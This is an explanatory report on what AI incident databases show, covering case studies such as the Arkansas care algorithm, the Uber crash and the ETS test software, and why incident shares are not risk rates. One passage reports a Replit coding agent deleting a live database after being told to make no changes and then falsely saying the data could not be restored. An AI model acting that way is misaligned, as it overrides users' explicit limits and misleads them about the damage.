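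People complained about the decisions, but neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the algorithm found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Those affected could see that their hours had fallen, but they could not easily tell whether the software had miscalculated or had correctly applied a harsh rule. The 19% figure is not the share of people who lost care, because some cuts may have followed from the formula as designed, and a miscalculation could in principle have given someone too many hours.

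Hoffmann argues that organisations using such systems should provide their own complaint procedures, in which a person reviews the decision, because only people with enough resources can go to court. In Arkansas, a reviewer who only checked that the official letter matched the software's output would have missed the problem. The reviewer would have needed the authority to question the calculation itself.

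### A court motion and a deleted database

Incident 1558, Sullivan & Cromwell's motion in the Prince Global Holdings bankruptcy case, involved a shorter chain of events. The lawyers were the last people who could catch the AI tool's legal errors before filing, and they either did not review the text or did not review it well enough. Their job was easier than the Michigan analyst's, because a lawyer can compare a statement about the law with the statute or judgment itself.

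The motion shows what the errors were but not why the tool made them. The model may not have learned the relevant law, it may not have been connected to a legal database, or a lawyer may have given it a misleading request. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include the drafting process around a legal-research tool, so the record covers how the firm worked as well as the model it used.

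A coding agent runs commands as well as writing text, so it can do harm before anyone can review its work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on social media that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

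Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Neither man's account establishes why the model issued the command. Masad's remedy would work whatever the cause, because an agent with no access to a live database cannot delete it.

### Missing abilities, unfamiliar conditions and wrong rules

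The Arkansas software is the clearest case of a system failing because its rules were wrong. It could have calculated the hours correctly without better data or a more powerful model, but it would have repeated the same mistakes until the rules changed.

Uber knew about the conditions that led to its crash, but its software had no way to expect a person crossing there. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company's training prepared them for it. Poor rules made the software's weakness more dangerous. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict jaywalking, kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and braked even when it could only soften a collision.

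Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is Uber's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied, so it does not show how the software would have handled other pedestrians.

Williams's arrest comes closest to a failure under difficult conditions. An algorithm that works well on licence photographs may do much worse with a shadowed face under a cap. The rule for which matches to show also contributed. King explains that operators can set a minimum similarity score, below which the software shows no candidates. With a strict enough minimum, the search might have returned nobody. The motion and the deleted database are harder to classify, because the evidence does not show whether the model was incapable of the task or had poor instructions or too much access.

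Investigators took a long time to supply the evidence for these distinctions. The NTSB adopted its report 20 months after the crash, and King wrote his more than three years after the arrest. Both relied on material that reporters could not have demanded, such as sensor data and sworn testimony. An annotator may label an incident long before such a report appears, and somebody then has to correct the label if the investigation contradicts it.

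Even a full investigation does not produce a percentage of blame for the AI. In Tempe, an attentive operator, Volvo's own brakes or software that kept a record of Herzberg's earlier positions would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In Detroit, the police could have rejected the image, found an eyewitness for the line-up or checked where Williams was at the time. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside the city. When any one of several changes would have prevented the harm, it makes little sense to attribute 60% of it to the software and 40% to people. The MIT labels nevertheless include a single main cause for each incident, and for both Tempe and Detroit that cause is "AI".

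## What share of incidents come from unreliable performance, and why it is not a risk rate

Unreliable performance accounts for between about a fifth and nearly half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, depending on who counted. Most of the difference comes from how each group defined a failure and whether annotators could give an incident more than one cause. The database doesn't record how often people use AI systems without trouble, so these shares can't be read as the chance that a system will fail.

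### Five estimates

Three of the estimates below use totals from the AI Incident Database's taxonomy pages. Another comes from Hoffmann, who applied her six mechanisms of harm to 200 randomly selected incidents. The newest comes from the *Risk Classification Overview*, a page by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

| Labels | Date | Incidents | Labeller | What counts as unreliable | Result |
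|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy | About 2021 | 100 | Georgetown students | Robustness failure, specification failure | 35 and 45, with overlaps |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | 2023 onwards | 188 in 2024 | Researchers and engineers | Generalization failure | 68 known, 24 potential |
| MIT labels | 2025 onwards | 988 | Language model | Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | 253 (26%) |
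| Hoffmann | October 2025 | 200, drawn at random | Hoffmann | Errors, malfunctions, degraded performance, biased output | 89 (44.5%) |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2025 or later | About 1,217 | Language model | All of domain 7, which is mostly 7.3 | 22% |

The CSET students labelled a very different archive from today's. They judged only four of their 100 incidents to be deliberate or expected. The language model behind the MIT labels marked 416 of 988 incidents (42%) as intentional, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now puts the figure at about half. The definitions of intent differ, but a sample with so few deliberate incidents is a poor guide to today's archive, which contains many scams. The share of the students' incidents with a robustness label, a specification label or both is also uncertain. It could be anywhere from 45% to 78%, because the two labels can overlap and annotators marked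 the cause as unknown in 22 incidents.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures labels don't give a firm percentage either, because the AI Incident Database's page for them doesn't show the total number of annotated incidents. Generalization failure is a known cause in 36% of annotated incidents if the total is still 188, and in a smaller share if annotators have added more incidents since 2024.

Hoffmann's sample is the only random one, so it is the only one that allows an estimate of sampling error. She labeled 89 of 200 incidents as failures. If her labels are right, the share in the whole database is probably between about 38% and 51%. This range doesn't account for the possibility that a second annotator would have labeled some incidents differently.

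The 22% in the last row covers all of domain 7, so it is an upper limit for subdomain 7.3. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* reports that the overwhelming majority of domain 7 incidents belong to 7.3. In the older set of 988 incidents, 253 of the 261 in domain 7 did.

### Why the estimates differ

Hoffmann's category is much wider than MIT's. She counts biased output as an AI failure, and one of her examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS made errors at its task, but the case fits MIT's definitions of unfair discrimination (1.1) and unequal performance (1.3) better than 7.3, and the model can assign only one subdomain.

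The AI Incident Database's MIT page lists 253 incidents in subdomain 7.3, 115 in subdomain 1.1, and 105 in subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information. Counting all three instead of only 7.3 raises the rough total from 253 to 473 of 988 incidents, or about 48%, which is inside the range for Hoffmann's sample. The close match is partly luck. The total includes some incidents that are not failures, because some discriminatory systems worked exactly as their owners wanted. It also leaves out subdomain 1.3, where the model put Robert Williams's arrest.

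Hoffmann also allowed one incident to have several mechanisms. She cites crashes involving driver-assistance software as both AI failures and failures of human oversight, because the software made a mistake and the driver did not correct it in time. Her 44.5% is therefore the share of incidents in which an AI failure played some part, and people could also have prevented the harm in many of them.

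The choice of mechanism can hide a very bad system, as it did with an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. ETS invalidated a result only if two staff members agreed. These reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and classed the rest as questionable. The government then cancelled the visas of people whose results were invalidated and began deporting them.

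A flag that appears on 97% of recordings gives almost no information about whether someone cheated. If 20% of the recordings were fraudulent and the software flagged all of them, still only 20.6% of the flagged recordings would be fraudulent.

Hoffmann nevertheless presents the case as a failure of human oversight, because the reviewers accepted an obviously abnormal result. Her reading is reasonable, but if annotators could record only one cause and chose hers, they would leave the case out of the count of unreliable systems, even though the software was close to useless.

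### Why the share has been falling

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the proportion of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. Malicious actors account for 35% of incidents in the whole dataset but 57% of those from 2025. Around half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. In his roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton described impersonation for profit as the largest and most repetitive thread among the new records.

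The number of failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls, because the total has grown quickly. Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) reported in TIME. Stanford University's annual AI Index gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to the security company RockCyber.

The initiative's written summary gives the direction of the trend but no yearly counts for subdomain 7.3, so the percentages in this example are invented. If unreliable systems had caused 25% of the 233 incidents in 2024 and 20% of the 362 in 2025, their share would have dropped by a fifth, but the number of incidents they caused would have risen by about a quarter, from 58 to 72. The number would have fallen only if their 2025 share had been below 16%.

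Something similar seems to have happened between the two sets of MIT figures. Malicious use incidents rose from 283 to 426, while domain 7 incidents went from 261 to roughly 268 (22% of 1,217). Domain 7's share fell from 26% to 22% even though its number of incidents hardly changed. The comparison is approximate because the initiative has revised its classification tool over time and may have relabelled some older incidents.

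Part of the decline may also come from the labels. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* listed false or misleading information among the categories whose share had risen since 2022. When a chatbot invents a fact, the model may put the incident in that category instead of in 7.3. As chatbots replaced older kinds of software in the news, some unreliable performance could have moved out of 7.3 in this way. The later version no longer mentions the rise in false or misleading information, so the effect may be small.

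The trend mostly shows that reports of fraud have grown faster than reports of failure, so it provides little evidence that AI systems have become more reliable.

### How a safer system can have more incidents

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count mixes up three things: how much people use a system, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The group includes McGregor and Mylius. For unreliable systems it helps to split the second item in two, since many errors harm nobody:

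*recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × chance that the harm reaches the database*

Exposure can be measured in miles driven, searches run or documents drafted. The following example uses invented numbers for two hospital note-taking programs to show how exposure affects the incident count.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
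| Notes with a serious error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Serious errors | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance that an error harms a patient | 1% | 1% |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that the harm reaches the database | 10% | 4% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 2 |
| Patients harmed per million notes | 10 | 100 |

Program A has five times as many incidents as program B, but a note from program B is ten times as likely to harm a patient. A hospital that chose the program with fewer incidents would buy the more dangerous one.

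The last factor in the formula, the chance of recording, can change the count even if the software doesn't change. If a newspaper began investigating program B and that chance rose from 4% to 40%, the program's recorded incidents would rise from 2 to 20. Someone comparing the two years might conclude that the program had become much worse.

### Automated driving and chatbots

Researchers can get closer to a real rate for automated driving in the United States, because companies must report certain crashes whether or not the press covers them. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required a report if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash had a specified consequence, such as an airbag deploying, a vehicle being towed or someone going to hospital.

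Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

The mileage is the weak part of this calculation. The researchers estimated the 2024 mileage from an industry association's running totals, which did not line up with calendar years. For 2025, they started from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaled them up to the whole industry using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate anywhere from roughly 4.4 to 7.5 crashes per million miles. That whole range is below the 2024 rate, so the rate seems fairly likely to have fallen, though the size of the drop is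 uncertain.

The rate also doesn't measure software errors. A crash counts if the system was in use, so the total can include cars that another driver hit. Several companies may report the same crash. Most of the reports concern property damage, and the calculation doesn't compare the systems with human drivers on the same roads. If the companies moved some of their driving to easier routes in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any improvement in the software.

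Chatbots have no equivalent reporting system, and the same researchers had to make much larger assumptions to study them. They asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support. Using a language model, they found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 12 were safety tests or articles about many users, so the model's estimate of the number of harmful conversations behind the 12 incidents ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000.

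The researchers then estimated the total from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT, assuming that other chatbots and their users behaved in the same way. They got 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million in 2024, and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025. By these estimates, the harmful proportion fell from 60% to 33% while the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds. This result is much less certain than the one for driving. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that exposure had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. Either way, no one could have worked out the scale of the problem from the 2 and the 12 alone.

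### Severity and harms without a single event

A simple count gives a fatal crash the same weight as a minor inconvenience. The students who applied CSET's first taxonomy rated 46 of their 100 incidents as negligible and six as severe. They also recorded deaths in eight incidents. Under their definitions, any death should make an incident at least "severe", but they rated at most seven that high, so even these ratings are not fully consistent.

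Weighting incidents by severity would help only if the ratings were dependable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a five-level severity scale, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 kinds of harm. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker's pilot, which used an earlier set of ten kinds, two human reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the language model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents.

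The scale applies to one incident at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many events. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy use and the effect on education when students rely on AI too much, neither of which usually produces an event that an editor could date and number.

Some harms are visible only in averages. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day. A 2024 evaluation found that officers took longer to reach emergency calls after the system was adopted and were less likely to make an arrest. A person who waited too long for help could not have known whether a gunfire alert was the reason. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each borrower would see only their own refusal, and the lender might replace the model before anyone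 noticed the pattern.

Incident counts also omit harm that AI prevents. If an automated car avoids a collision that a human driver would have caused, nobody files a report. A full assessment of automated driving would have to subtract those avoided crashes from the crashes that automated cars cause.

### What the counts are good for

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen in ordinary use. After the Arkansas case, no supplier of care software could reasonably argue that a wrong rule for cerebral palsy was only a theoretical danger. Mengesha and colleagues also use incident databases to estimate the minimum amount of harm, reasoning that the true total cannot be lower than the recorded one. This works as long as the records are accurate, so someone must check the allegations and remove duplicates.

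Hoffmann found at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest linked to faulty facial recognition. We can't calculate an error rate from these incidents without knowing how many searches police ran. But repeated incidents make it hard to dismiss what happened to Williams as one detective's mistake or a problem in one place, and they give other police forces a reason to check their own procedures.

Engineers can also use incidents to decide what to test. A police force could run poor photographs of people who are not in its collection through its software and measure how often it still returns a list of candidates. ETS could have tested its software on recordings of people known to have taken their own tests. If the software had flagged nearly all of them, ETS would have known before anyone lost a visa that it did not work.
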